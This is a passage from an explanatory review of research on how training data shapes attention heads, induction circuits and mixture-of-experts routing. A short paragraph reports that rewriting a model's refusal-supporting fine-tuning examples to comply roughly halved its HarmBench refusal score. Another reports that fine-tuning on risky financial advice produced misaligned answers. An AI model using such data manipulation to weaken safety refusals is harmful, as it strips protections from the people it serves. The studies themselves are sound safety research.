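#### One head or many?

Different induction heads learn from much the same examples. The researchers compared three induction heads in Pythia-14M with three other heads. The induction heads shared many of their most influential examples with each other, but far fewer with the other heads. The researchers also took the 100,000 examples that most helped one induction head and scored them for every head in the model. The scores were roughly ten times as high for induction heads as for most other heads. Deleting or repeating examples chosen for one induction head changed the other induction heads too.

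The rankings therefore show which data builds the mechanism, but not why it forms in one head rather than another. In Pythia-160M, the same intervention strengthened some heads and weakened others. One head's induction score dropped by 0.26, and the head stopped behaving like an induction head. An example can apparently help a model learn induction while weakening a particular induction head, because another head performs induction instead.

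This influence is what one would expect from shared structure. XML and university courses have little in common as subjects, but they can strengthen the same heads because both are repetitive.

### Gradual accumulation behind an abrupt change

Chen, Luo and Pan divided Pythia-14M's training data into 100-step intervals and found influential examples spread evenly across them, with similar influence scores throughout. The examples were not concentrated just before or during the steep rise in the model's induction score, which occurs between about steps 1,200 and 2,000.

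This is weak evidence on its own. The published algorithm scores all the examples using a single set of model parameters, and Pythia's developers had shuffled the training data, so we would expect an even spread whether or not the model became more responsive to such examples over time.

In one of two interventions, the researchers replaced the influential examples in steps 1,400–1,500 with influential examples from steps 1,000–1,100, 1,300–1,400 or 1,900–2,000. All three sets worked clearly better than random replacements, so the texts that happened to arrive during the rise were not special.

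In the other experiment, they blocked the gradients of a random 95% of the examples while the head was forming. The head's score still increased noticeably. A batch of 1,024 sequences would have about 51 left, and their average gradient should point in roughly the same direction as the full batch's, with more noise. Deleting the top 10%, by contrast, removes the examples that push hardest in the useful direction.

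Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that induction heads form through steady accumulation. Ordinary text keeps pushing the model towards induction, influential examples push it harder, and the change becomes visible once enough of these effects have built up. The toy network that learned about dogs and sparrows also learned each distinction quite suddenly, although its training data never changed.

Looking for a surge of influential data is unlikely to help predict when generalisation will begin, because the data can stay much the same while the head goes from barely detectable to nearly complete. Any warning would have to come from a change in how the model responds to the same data, and detecting that change requires measuring influence at successive checkpoints.

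#### Where examples come from and when they arrive

Lee, Smith and colleagues varied when they gave induction patterns extra weight, and found that it helped most as the heads began to form and could do harm earlier. Chen, Luo and Pan found that influential examples from any period work, but they varied where the examples came from and always used them at steps 1,400–1,500. Both findings may hold, since repetitive text could be equally useful whichever part of the corpus it comes from and still be more useful at some times in training than at others.

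The interventions in the two studies helped at roughly comparable stages. Chen, Luo and Pan added examples to Pythia-14M at step 900, when the model was about 56% of the way to the middle of its rise in induction score. In Lee, Smith and colleagues' experiment, the earliest starting point at which extra weight clearly sped up learning was step 4,000, about 57% of the way to step 7,000, when the heads normally formed. The models and interventions differ, so the close match may be a coincidence.

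Adding natural examples gradually between steps 900 and 1,400 worked better than adding them all at step 900, which is another hint that timing matters. Chen, Luo and Pan think that gradual insertion disrupts training less. But it also moves most of the examples closer to when the head forms, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Do induction heads cause in-context learning?

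In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to improve its later predictions. Chen, Luo and Pan measured it as the loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the first 50. A more negative result means the model makes better use of context. For example, losses of 3.0 and 4.2 would give −1.2.

Repeating the influential examples improved both the induction heads and in-context learning, and deleting them hindered both. The researchers call this causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. It is stronger evidence than the two appearing at about the same time. But the intervention changed the training data and not just the heads, so the repetitive text could also have trained other components to use earlier context. The researchers acknowledge that such hidden factors remain possible.

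Switching off an induction head in a finished model avoids this problem, but Barez and colleagues point out that it shows only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. Olsson and colleagues took a third approach and changed the architecture, which let them act on the mechanism without changing the data. They built the previous-token head's function into the attention calculation so that the induction mechanism could form within a single layer.

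### What the method leaves out

Mechanistic Data Attribution counts only an example's direct effect on the chosen head. Suppose a text improves a previous-token head that the induction head depends on, but leaves the induction head's own parameters unchanged. The method assigns the text no influence, even if the induction head could not have formed without it. Chen, Luo and Pan considered adding up influence along the whole path, but decided this would introduce too much noise and mix up the contributions of the two heads.

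The retraining experiments also cover only very small models. For OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B, the researchers ranked the training examples but did not retrain. The ranking took 384 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with about 12 for Pythia-14M. The top-ranked examples included words in alphabetical order, tables of monthly figures and lists of television episodes, which repeat a format more than exact tokens.

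Chen, Luo and Pan suggest that induction heads in larger models respond to more abstract kinds of repetition. That is plausible, but OLMo-2 was also trained on different data from Pythia, which might explain the difference. Nobody has shown that deleting these examples would make a head form more slowly in OLMo-2.

The same formula could apply to other targets if researchers can define a suitable score. The paper includes a few top-ranked texts for features found by sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into more interpretable parts. One feature in Pythia-70M was linked to mathematical notation. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces influence to a symbolic description of a model's behaviour. Targets like these may have no equivalent of the random repeated sequences that make induction easy to test.

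### Are influential examples the right ones to show next?

The most direct practical use of these rankings would be to choose later training data. Chen, Luo and Pan tried this by giving the 2,000 most influential texts for Pythia-14M to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, which extracted about 900 patterns and wrote programs to generate new text from them. They then added the synthetic text to the training data of four models:

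| Model | Induction score without synthetic text | Score with synthetic text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| Pythia-31M | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

Patterns extracted for the smallest model therefore helped Pythia-160M, a model more than ten times as large. They worked better than patterns extracted for Pythia-160M, which raised its score by only 2.6%. Adding influential data did not noticeably harm the models' general language modelling or factual knowledge.

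The researchers measured these gains at the end of the period in which the heads form. The heads in their other experiments ended up with similar scores anyway, so these heads probably formed sooner rather than becoming permanently better.

The amount of data also matters. In Pythia-14M, synthetic text worked better than natural text when the researchers added up to 50,000 examples, but natural text worked better at 100,000. They attribute the reversal to the synthetic text's limited variety.

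#### Changing the weight or changing the answer

Rankings have been less useful for fine-tuning. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), including all three creators of Mechanistic Data Attribution, fine-tuned four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to find examples that should make a model more or less likely to admit that it can't answer a question. Then they took the 2.5% at each end of the ranking and either deleted them or doubled their weight. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction.

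Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked much better. Models more often responded that a question was unanswerable when the researchers rewrote the answers to say so, and less often when they rewrote them to attempt a reply. The effect was larger and lasted longer than the effect of rewriting random examples.

Refusal of harmful requests showed a similar pattern. OLMo2-7B initially scored 0.841 on a safety test called HarmBench. Rewriting the examples that were supposed to support refusal, so that they complied instead, lowered the score to 0.416. Doing the same to random examples lowered it to 0.631. Doubling the weight of the supposedly helpful examples should have raised the score but lowered it slightly, to 0.816. On another safety test, the choice of examples made little difference. Rewriting the supposedly helpful ones gave a score of 0.334, and rewriting random ones gave 0.346.

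These experiments show that the influence scores can identify prompts where a different answer would have a large effect. They don't confirm the original scores, because a new answer produces a new gradient. The large effect may be partly due to the subject of the prompts, since many of the selected prompts were unanswerable questions. Choosing prompts by how strongly the model represented them as unanswerable worked about as well as using the scores when the new answers discouraged abstention, but worse when they encouraged it.

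#### When filtering does little

Rosser and Lee report even weaker results in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and tried to prevent seven behaviours, such as using bold text and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top 10% or 25% of examples, as ranked by EK-FAC or several other methods, mostly worked no better than removing random ones. Refusal was the main exception.

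Their results also suggest that rewriting has limits. They deleted all the markers for bold text from the training data, and the model still used bold just as often. Training only on coding problems also brought out most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model already had these behaviours before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning only made it act more consistently as an assistant.

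EK-FAC did only slightly better than random selection even when the responsible data was known. A model fine-tuned on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing half the data at random reduced this to 13.9%, and removing the half that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced it to 12.2%. A language model that read the examples picked out almost all the financial advice, and removing its selection reduced the rate to zero.

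The contrast with induction heads may come partly from what the researchers measured. Chen, Luo and Pan tracked how quickly a new mechanism formed, and their interventions clearly changed its speed. If they had compared only the final scores, they would have found little effect. Rosser and Lee measured how models behaved after fine-tuning, when there may have been many other ways to reach the same result.

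#### Past influence and future value

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that the examples that mattered most in the past are not necessarily the best ones to use next. They define the value of a change to the data as the resulting change in some measure of performance, given:

- the current checkpoint
- the mixture of data
- the remaining training budget.

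Data that helped a model learn an ability may be redundant afterwards, and other data may become useful only after the model has learned something else. In the simplified calculation above, for example, repetitive text provides no further training signal for an induction head's query matrix once the head attends to the right position.

The unit of data can matter as much as the timing. Matlin and colleagues describe an attempt to make Pythia-160M less toxic by finding the documents that influenced its toxic output. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model substantially worse at predicting text. Targeting about 2% of individual tokens during pretraining instead cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level, with little loss of fluency.

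Matlin and colleagues propose using attribution to discover general properties of useful data. Developers could then look for those properties in new text without recalculating influence. To justify the effort, the resulting selection rule should outperform less compute-intensive methods given the same total computation, including what was used to discover the rule.

The synthetic text of Chen, Luo and Pan partly meets this standard because patterns found with one model helped three others. However, all four were Pythia models trained on the same collection of text, and the researchers did not compare methods using the same amount of compute. The obvious alternative is to search for highly repetitive text with a program that needs no gradients.

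## Do components become more specialised as training goes on?

XML files and lists of university courses share a mechanism in the sense that both help to build induction heads. But "shared" can also mean that one component serves many kinds of example, and the two kinds of sharing can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has three attention heads, A, B and C, and reads texts with brackets and texts with repeated phrases:

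| Stage | Texts with brackets rely on | Texts with repeated phrases rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Early | A, B or C, depending on the text | A, B or C, depending on the text |
| Late | A | B |

By the late stage, all the texts with brackets share a mechanism, which they did not before, but A is used for one kind of text instead of two. The change can therefore be described as either more sharing between texts or more specialisation in A. The same ambiguity applies to experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

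In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measure how consistent and how specific circuits are. A circuit is the set of components that a model relies on for a task. It is consistent if the same components recur across examples of the task, and specific if other tasks don't depend on it.

They tested five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each example, they kept the 10% of components with the highest importance scores. A component belonged to the task's circuit if it appeared for at least half of the examples. They then repeated the analysis with single neurons instead of whole components:

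| Unit | Typical share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons in MLP blocks | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Whole components were consistent but not specific, while the reverse was true of neurons. This is partly because Gemma 2 2B has only 234 components. Each circuit has room for about 24, and the model's 26 MLP blocks fill nearly all of that room, so any two tasks are bound to share most of their circuits. Whether a component looks specialised therefore depends on how finely researchers divide the network.

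### Measuring the complexity of one head

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed individual heads through training. Their measure is based on λ, the complexity term in the free energy formula of singular learning theory. The local learning coefficient applies λ to the neighbourhood of one checkpoint:

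λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)], as ε approaches zero

V(ε) is the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the checkpoint's loss. If the volume shrinks quickly as ε gets smaller, the parameters have to be set precisely and λ is high.

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its loss is w². The loss stays below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. Halving ε shrinks this range to 71% of its original width, which gives a λ of 0.5. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter around zero, the range shrinks only to 84% and λ is 0.25. If w has no effect on the loss, λ is zero.

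Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a large network. Researchers instead sample settings near the checkpoint, as they do for the Bayesian influence function, and calculate

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss at the checkpoint)

where n is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the sampler favours low losses.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues refined the coefficient by letting only one head's parameters vary and by measuring the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as code. Used together, these changes give an estimate of how much information the head holds about the patterns in that data.

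The estimate assumes that the checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training, so the researchers trust the ranking of the heads more than the exact values.

### How sixteen heads grew apart

The model studied was a transformer with about 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads, with no MLP blocks. It trained for 50,000 steps on text from the Pile. It first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns. Previous-token heads formed next, followed by induction heads.

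The heads' coefficients followed similar curves at first and then diverged. Clustering the curves by shape produced groups that matched the functional types of head the researchers had identified in other ways, such as by ablation.

By the end of training, heads that carried out a simple procedure, such as induction, had low coefficients, while heads that had memorised many multigrams (common sequences of tokens that may contain gaps, as in "prevent ... from") had high ones. Among the multigram heads, the number of memorised sequences accounted for about 80% of the variation in the coefficient within each layer, but there were only 11 such heads.

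The model's two induction heads carried out the same procedure but had specialised in different material. Their coefficients were almost the same on the Pile, but one head had a much higher coefficient on code. Ablation showed that this head also mattered more for predicting repeated punctuation and symbols. It formed several thousand steps after the other one.

A head's coefficient can also fall during training. A fall suggests that the head can keep the loss low with less information, which doesn't establish that the model performs better on new inputs. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues note a parallel with the cleanup phase in modular addition, but they prefer not to call a rise memorisation and a fall generalisation because the meaning of those terms is unclear.

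#### The multigram circuit

The refined coefficient also led the researchers to a circuit that nobody had described. A one-layer transformer can learn simple multigrams, so they used the predictions of such a model as data that contained only simple patterns. Around the time the previous-token heads formed, the two-layer model's heads began to hold relatively less information about this data. The drop was much larger for multigram heads in the first layer than for those in the second.

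The researchers suspected that the first-layer heads were losing simple multigrams because they had begun to supply information to second-layer heads that were learning more complex patterns. To test this, they disrupted the signal from the first-layer multigram heads to a second-layer head that matches brackets. This began to raise the loss on nested brackets at about the time they had predicted.

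Individual heads changed roles during training. At step 8,500, one first-layer head helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transformation". By the end of training, it mainly helped to close brackets. Another first-layer head initially predicted "ago" in phrases such as "one year ago". A second-layer head later took over this task, although it had shown no sign of involvement at step 8,500. The original head continued to predict "ago" only as the end of a word, as in "Santiago".

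### How a head responds to a change in the data

The coefficient measures how much information a head holds, but not whether the head supports or opposes a particular prediction. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025; presented at the ICLR conference in 2026) introduced susceptibilities to measure this.

Suppose a small share h of the training data is replaced with something else, such as legal text. Let φ be the rise in the model's overall loss when only one head's parameters move away from the checkpoint. The head's susceptibility is the rate at which the average value of φ changes with h, divided by a constant:

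susceptibility = (1 / nβ) × d(average φ) / dh = −covariance of (φ, loss on the new mixture − loss on the old one, per unit of h)

The second form lets researchers estimate the response from samples around one checkpoint, without training on the new mixture. This form resembles the Bayesian influence function, except that one of the two quantities belongs to a component instead of a test example.

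Susceptibilities can also be calculated for a single token in its context. After subtracting each head's average, the researchers interpret the sign as follows:

- **Negative.** Changes to the head that harm the model overall also make this token less likely, so the head normally supports the prediction.
- **Positive.** Changes that harm the model overall make this token more likely, so the head normally suppresses it.

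Baker and colleagues applied the method to the same kind of 3-million-parameter model. They took 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of measurements. These were the top three:

| Pattern | Share of variation in first-layer heads | Share in second-layer heads |
|---|---|---|
| Word boundaries | 95.34% | 99.14% |
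| Induction | 1.83% | 0.39% |
| Bracket matching | 0.73% | 0.11% |

The heads responded almost uniformly to word boundaries. The induction pattern separated the five heads that earlier research had assigned to the induction circuit from all the others. Those five tended to support repeated sequences, while the others tended to suppress them. This separation appeared in all four training runs examined. The link between the third pattern and bracket matching was less clear.

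The method therefore recovered a known circuit without prior knowledge of which heads to look for. But the differences between heads made up only a small part of their responses, so heads can have distinct roles and still respond in nearly the same way to most of the data.

Individual susceptibility scores need more checking. Baker and colleagues say the effect of the sampler's settings is still poorly understood. The scores also correlated very little with the effects of ablating the heads. The researchers take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain different information from ablation, but it also means ablation doesn't confirm the scores token by token.

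Later research extends the method. In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Murfet and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M. They found responses to hundreds of patterns, from basic syntax to the conventions of particular subjects, and report that this structure persists across model sizes. *Patterning* (ICML 2026) uses susceptibilities to choose training data. Reweighting examples along the main directions of response could speed up or delay the formation of structure in a small language model.

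### Specialised heads in a larger model

The evidence so far comes mostly from very small models. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1,024 attention heads. It used 40 checkpoints from the first 838 billion tokens of training, plus the final model, which had trained on 2.7 trillion tokens.

At each checkpoint, they gave the model 160 facts in sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". They traced each prediction back through the network, keeping only the connections that contributed more than a set amount. Then they sorted the heads by when they took part:

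- General heads contribute throughout the sentence.
- Entity heads contribute mainly to names and answers.
- Relation heads contribute to answers of one type, such as capital cities.
- Answer-specific heads contribute only to the answers of particular facts.
- Inactive heads do none of these things.

Each head counted only towards the broadest category it qualified for. Over training, the number of general heads rose from 94 to 233, relation heads from 8 to 78, and answer-specific heads from 11 to 99. General heads' share of the active heads fell from 83% to 55%.

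This makes the model as a whole more specialised, but individual heads mostly did not go from general to specialised roles. Hakimi and colleagues calculated how often heads changed category between successive checkpoints:

| Category | Stayed the same | Most common change |
|---|---|---|
| General | 95% | To relation, 4% |
| Relation | 72% | To general, 11% |
| Answer-specific | 48% | To inactive, 29% |
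| Inactive | 96% | To answer-specific, 3% |

Relation heads were more likely to become general than the reverse. New specialised heads came mostly from inactive ones. At least 600 heads were inactive at every checkpoint, so the 3% that became answer-specific made up 18 or more heads each time.

Answer-specific heads also had the highest turnover. At the last intermediate checkpoint, their overlap with those in the final model was only about 0.2, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. At that level, two sets of 100 heads would have about 33 in common. This checkpoint is 1.9 trillion training tokens before the final model, although Hakimi and colleagues describe it as the one just before. A head can enter this category because of a single fact, so some of the turnover may be noise. The researchers report that moderate changes to the threshold did not alter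 the overall trends.

MLP blocks appeared much more stable, and most stayed general. However, the researchers used a stricter threshold for these blocks, and they acknowledge that specialisation among the many neurons in each block could go unnoticed.

### The same algorithm with different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) examined whether a model starts to solve a task in another way when its heads change roles. They studied Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. One task was to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should prefer "Mary".

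In the finished 160-million-parameter model, heads of different types solve the task in stages:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. Copy suppression heads separately make the repeated name less likely.

The heads in these roles changed during training. One head in this model began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. On another task, which involves choosing a later year, the main head for finding the next item in a sequence stopped doing this near the end of training, just as a head in a higher layer started. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable.

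To test whether the algorithm persisted, Tigges and colleagues identified the heads that filled each role at successive checkpoints and measured how much of each stage's effect came from them. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy suppression heads. These shares stayed stable once the circuit had formed, in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

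This is good evidence that an algorithm can persist while the heads that carry it out change. However, it covers only one simple task in one family of models, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. Chen, Luo and Pan's finding that one change to the training data can weaken some heads and strengthen others is consistent with that evidence.

### Consistency can fall during training

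Li and Subramani found that, for most of the training of OLMo-2-1B, examples of a task came to rely on less similar components. They examined ten checkpoints from a run of about 4 trillion tokens, looking for components that appeared in the circuits of at least 95% of a task's examples. Within the first 32 billion tokens, these components peaked at 44–67% of each example's circuit, depending on the task. From 399 billion tokens until the last phase of training, they made up 19–26% for the task with John and Mary, 7–19% for addition and 0–7% for Boolean logic.

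High consistency early in training is not a sign of generalisation, because a model that can't yet do a task may process every example in the same crude way. Accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks was close to chance for most of the run, so the circuits for those tasks during that period don't describe a successful method.

In the last phase, which used curated data, accuracy on a task that involves copying the name of a colour rose from 38% to 98%. Consistency on that task rose to 30–33%, but on the task with John and Mary it fell to 7%. Li and Subramani did not report how specific the circuits were at each checkpoint, so their results don't show whether the components became more specialised.

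### Following a function instead of a head

These changes are a problem for any method that tracks influence through a fixed component. Researchers who measured influence only through the early name-mover head in Pythia-160M might have concluded that the model lost the ability to copy names after 30 billion tokens, even though it could still do the task.

The alternative is to find the heads that perform a function at each checkpoint, as Tigges and colleagues did, and measure influence through all of them. This requires a test for the function that works no matter which head performs it. For induction, the test can use repeated random sequences.

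Without such a test, a mechanism that has moved can look like one that has just formed. In the model of Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, a first-layer head was already predicting "ago" by step 8,500. Someone who watched only the second-layer head that eventually made this prediction would have thought the model learned it after that step.

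## Do training examples come to share routes in a mixture-of-experts model?

The routers in a mixture-of-experts model assign each token a weight for every expert. These weights partly show which components matter for an input, something researchers have to work out in an ordinary transformer. *Grokking in Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2026) uses the weights to test whether training examples take more similar routes through a model as it trains, and proposes this similarity as a sign of generalisation.

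Li and colleagues studied OLMoE, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. Each of its 16 layers has 64 experts and a router that sends each token to eight of them. They used ten checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 1,100,000, and 10,000 training examples from each of four domains: maths, code, books (for commonsense knowledge) and pages about organic chemistry.

### From routing weights to a pathway

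Li and colleagues turn an input into a pathway in four steps:

1. In each layer, average every expert's routing weight over all the tokens in the input.
2. Rank the experts by average weight.
3. Keep experts from the top of the ranking until their combined weight passes 70%.
4. Join the lists from all the layers in order.

Suppose a model has three layers, and these are the leading experts for one input:

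| Layer | Average routing weights | Experts kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expert 3: 0.45, expert 1: 0.30, expert 7: 0.15 | 3, 1 |
| 2 | Expert 5: 0.80, expert 4: 0.10 | 5 |
| 3 | Expert 9: 0.50, expert 2: 0.25, expert 6: 0.15 | 9, 2 |

The pathway is (3, 1 | 5 | 9, 2).

Averaging hides the routes of individual tokens. In one text, some tokens might go from expert 3 to expert 5 and the rest from expert 1 to expert 8. In another, some might go from 3 to 8 and the rest from 1 to 5. The two texts could have the same pathway even though none of their tokens follow the same route.

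A pathway describes how a checkpoint processes an input, not how a training example influenced the model. OLMoE made roughly one pass through its training data, so any given checkpoint may not yet have trained on some of the examples in the study. Those examples still have pathways at that checkpoint, even though they have not influenced it.

### Measuring the distance between pathways

Li and colleagues compare two pathways using edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. If the units are experts, turning (3, 1 | 5 | 9, 2) into (3 | 5 | 9, 1) takes one deletion in the first layer and one substitution in the third, so the distance is 2.

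The paper does not specify whether the distance counts edits to experts or to characters, and it does not link to code for the measure. Li and colleagues write each pathway as a text string, such as "3,1-5-9,2", and ordinary string-comparison software would count characters. The distance in the example would then be 3, because a comma must also be deleted. A bigger problem is that replacing expert 12 with expert 17 would take one edit, while replacing it with expert 47 would take two. Expert numbers are arbitrary labels, so renumbering the experts could change the distance without any change in the model.

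The published figures do not show whether training examples come to share routes. Distances between whole pathways are typically around 540. An edit distance cannot exceed the length of the longer sequence, so if the units are experts, the longer pathway in a typical pair lists at least 34 experts per layer, more than half of those available. But the distances for single layers range from only about 6 to 16, which would add up to at most 256 across sixteen layers, so the two sets of figures must use different units or settings.

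The distance also depends on the order of the experts. If two experts have average weights of 0.021 and 0.020, a small change in weight can swap their positions, which may add two edits. A fall in distance could therefore reflect more stable rankings rather than examples sharing more experts.

### Similar routes, then divergence, then convergence

Li and colleagues describe three stages. At first, most examples follow nearly identical routes. The routes then diverge as the model memorises individual examples. Finally, the routes of related examples converge, even though the loss on those examples has stopped changing.

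They count an example as memorised once its loss stays below a threshold and close to its final value. For organic chemistry, they tried thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0. This criterion is loose, because a loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct token. They chose the thresholds so that 20–25% of the examples in each domain qualified before the final checkpoint. The main results on distance come from following the groups that qualified at steps 125,000 and 245,000.

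The distances in the paper's graphs cover roughly these ranges:

| Pairs of examples | Range of average distances over training |
|---|---|
| Both maths | 520–550 |
| Both code | 505–530 |
| Both commonsense | 480–580 |
| Both organic chemistry | 520–580 |
| One maths, one code | 515–545 |

By this measure, the routes were never nearly identical. Even the lowest average distance is about 480, and for maths and code the entire rise and fall is only about 5% of the distance.

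Distances between routes fell most steeply in the early layers and less in later ones, but in the last layer they rose after memorisation. Li and colleagues suggest that early layers develop processing that suits many inputs, while later layers keep more flexibility for particular tasks. They did not test this by altering the routes.

Some of the change may come from outside the routers. Li and colleagues found that the overall size of the routers' parameters settled fastest and that of the experts' parameters slowest. Even after a router's parameters stop changing, it can send an example to different experts if earlier layers produce a different vector for that example.

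### A consistency score with two meanings

A second measure, pathway consistency, concerns the route of a single input. Each router has one vector per expert, which it compares with a token's vector to score that expert. Li and colleagues average the expert vectors in each layer, weighted by the input's routing weights, to get a vector e(ℓ). Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

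consistency = 1 − average over neighbouring layers of [cos(e(ℓ), e(ℓ+1)) / largest such cosine]

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Comparing vectors from different routers assumes that neighbouring layers represent information in similar ways. This is plausible because each layer only adds to the residual stream.

The paper contradicts itself about what a high score means. According to its formula and the accompanying text, a higher score means more erratic transitions, but the paper interprets the rising scores in its results as routes becoming smoother. The same conflict appears in an earlier version, *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025). The graphs support the conclusion that routes become smoother if they leave out the formula's "1 −", but contradict it if they follow the formula as written.

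Dividing by the largest cosine causes a separate problem, because the score then depends only on how even the cosines are. Cosines of 0.1 throughout give the same score as cosines of 0.9 throughout. If a model has three cosines of 0.4 and one of them rises to 0.8, the score rises from 0 to 0.33. A higher score is supposed to mean a more erratic route, but no two layers have become less similar.

The consistency score does not compare examples with each other, so it can't show that they share routes. Its main graphs also follow different groups of examples, memorised at steps 490,000 and 615,000.

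### Other explanations for the fall in distance

Li and colleagues repeated the distance analysis with cutoffs of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the routing weight. The distance fell after memorisation at every cutoff, and also when they varied the criteria for memorisation. These checks make it unlikely that the trend depends on one choice of cutoff or criteria, but they cover only organic chemistry.

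#### A change that affects all examples

OLMoE's training included a load-balancing loss, which penalises using some experts much more than others. If this or some other general effect had made all routes more similar, the distance between maths and code examples should have fallen too. Instead, it fluctuated without a steady decline. This is the paper's best evidence that convergence is limited to related examples.

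The distances give less support for shared routes. A maths example was about as far from a code example as from another maths example. If each domain had developed its own shared routes, we would expect pairs from different domains to be clearly further apart than pairs from the same domain.

#### More even or more concentrated routing

Routing entropy is high when an input's weight is spread evenly over the experts and low when a few experts dominate. Across 141,530 pairs of examples, Li and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between entropy and distance, so entropy accounts for about 6% of the variation. They conclude that changes in routing balance are unlikely to explain the trend.

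This doesn't follow, because the calculation pools pairs from different checkpoints and domains. Suppose the average distance fell steadily by 30 over ten checkpoints, while pairs at each checkpoint had a standard deviation of 60. The checkpoint would account for only about 2.5% of the variation among all pairs, even though it predicted the average perfectly. Likewise, a factor that explains 6% of the variation among pairs could explain the whole trend in the average. A better test would compare average entropy with average distance at each checkpoint, separately for each group.

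#### Shorter lists of experts

Li and colleagues did not control for the length of the pathways. Suppose two inputs use experts (3, 1) and (4, 6) in a layer, which gives a distance of 2. If both inputs later concentrate their weight on their top expert, the lists become (3) and (4), and the distance falls to 1 even though the inputs still have no experts in common.

The distances depend heavily on list length, as the cutoff experiment shows. Raising the cutoff from 70% to 80% lengthened the lists and increased the distances for organic chemistry by roughly 110. At that rate, lowering it by about three percentage points would reduce the distance by 30, as much as the entire range for maths. A slight concentration of routing could have a similar effect.

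The comparison of maths and code is some evidence against this explanation, since shorter lists in both domains should also have reduced the distance between them. But the lists could have shortened only in the memorised groups. Dividing each distance by the length of the longer pathway would test the explanation more directly. In the earlier version, Li and colleagues mention a normalised distance when comparing pathways with benchmark scores, but the trends over training use raw distances. Another option would be to keep a fixed number of experts per layer and count those that two examples share, regardless of order.

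#### A second model

Li and colleagues also trained nanoMoE, a model with 55 million parameters, on about 25 billion tokens of web text. They measured pathways for 7,857 training examples related to commonsense knowledge and again found that distances fell after memorisation.

This makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to OLMoE, but the evidence is thin. The ten checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart and training ended at step 50,000, so for the group memorised at step 45,000, the trend after memorisation rests on two checkpoints.

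### What other studies of routing found

Several studies have followed routing during training, although none repeats the comparison of pathways. Their results suggest that much of the routing settles early and that whether routes later converge depends on the model and the data.

*FLAME-MoE* (2025) compared the experts selected for each token during training with those selected for it at the end. The overlap rose sharply in the first few thousand steps and passed 70% in most layers by the middle of training. Deeper layers generally settled sooner, which may help explain why the late changes in OLMoE were largest in its early layers. But a token can keep the same experts whether or not other tokens share them, so early settling doesn't show whether different examples come to share routes.

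*Chain-of-Experts* (2025) studied a design in which experts within a layer process a token one after another. When the model trained on general text, tokens increasingly reused a small set of transitions between experts, particularly in deeper layers, but the transitions became more varied when it trained on maths problems. The researchers interpret both results as progress. They see reuse as a sign of efficient general routes, and variety as a sign that the model is learning to separate different kinds of problem. If either change can count as progress, increasing reuse alone is weak evidence of generalisation.

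Routing can also become less specific to the type of input. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) measured how much an input's category revealed about its routing. This link formed early, then weakened after the eighth epoch as the model spread its tokens over more experts, though it did not disappear.

Some distinctions may never appear in the routing. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Output Dilution*, looked for experts that specialise in moral content at 11 OLMoE checkpoints and found none. In the final model, no expert's average routing probability differed by more than 1.8 percentage points between moral and neutral texts. The test is narrow, but it shows that a model can represent a distinction without using separate routes for it.

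#### Changes inside the experts

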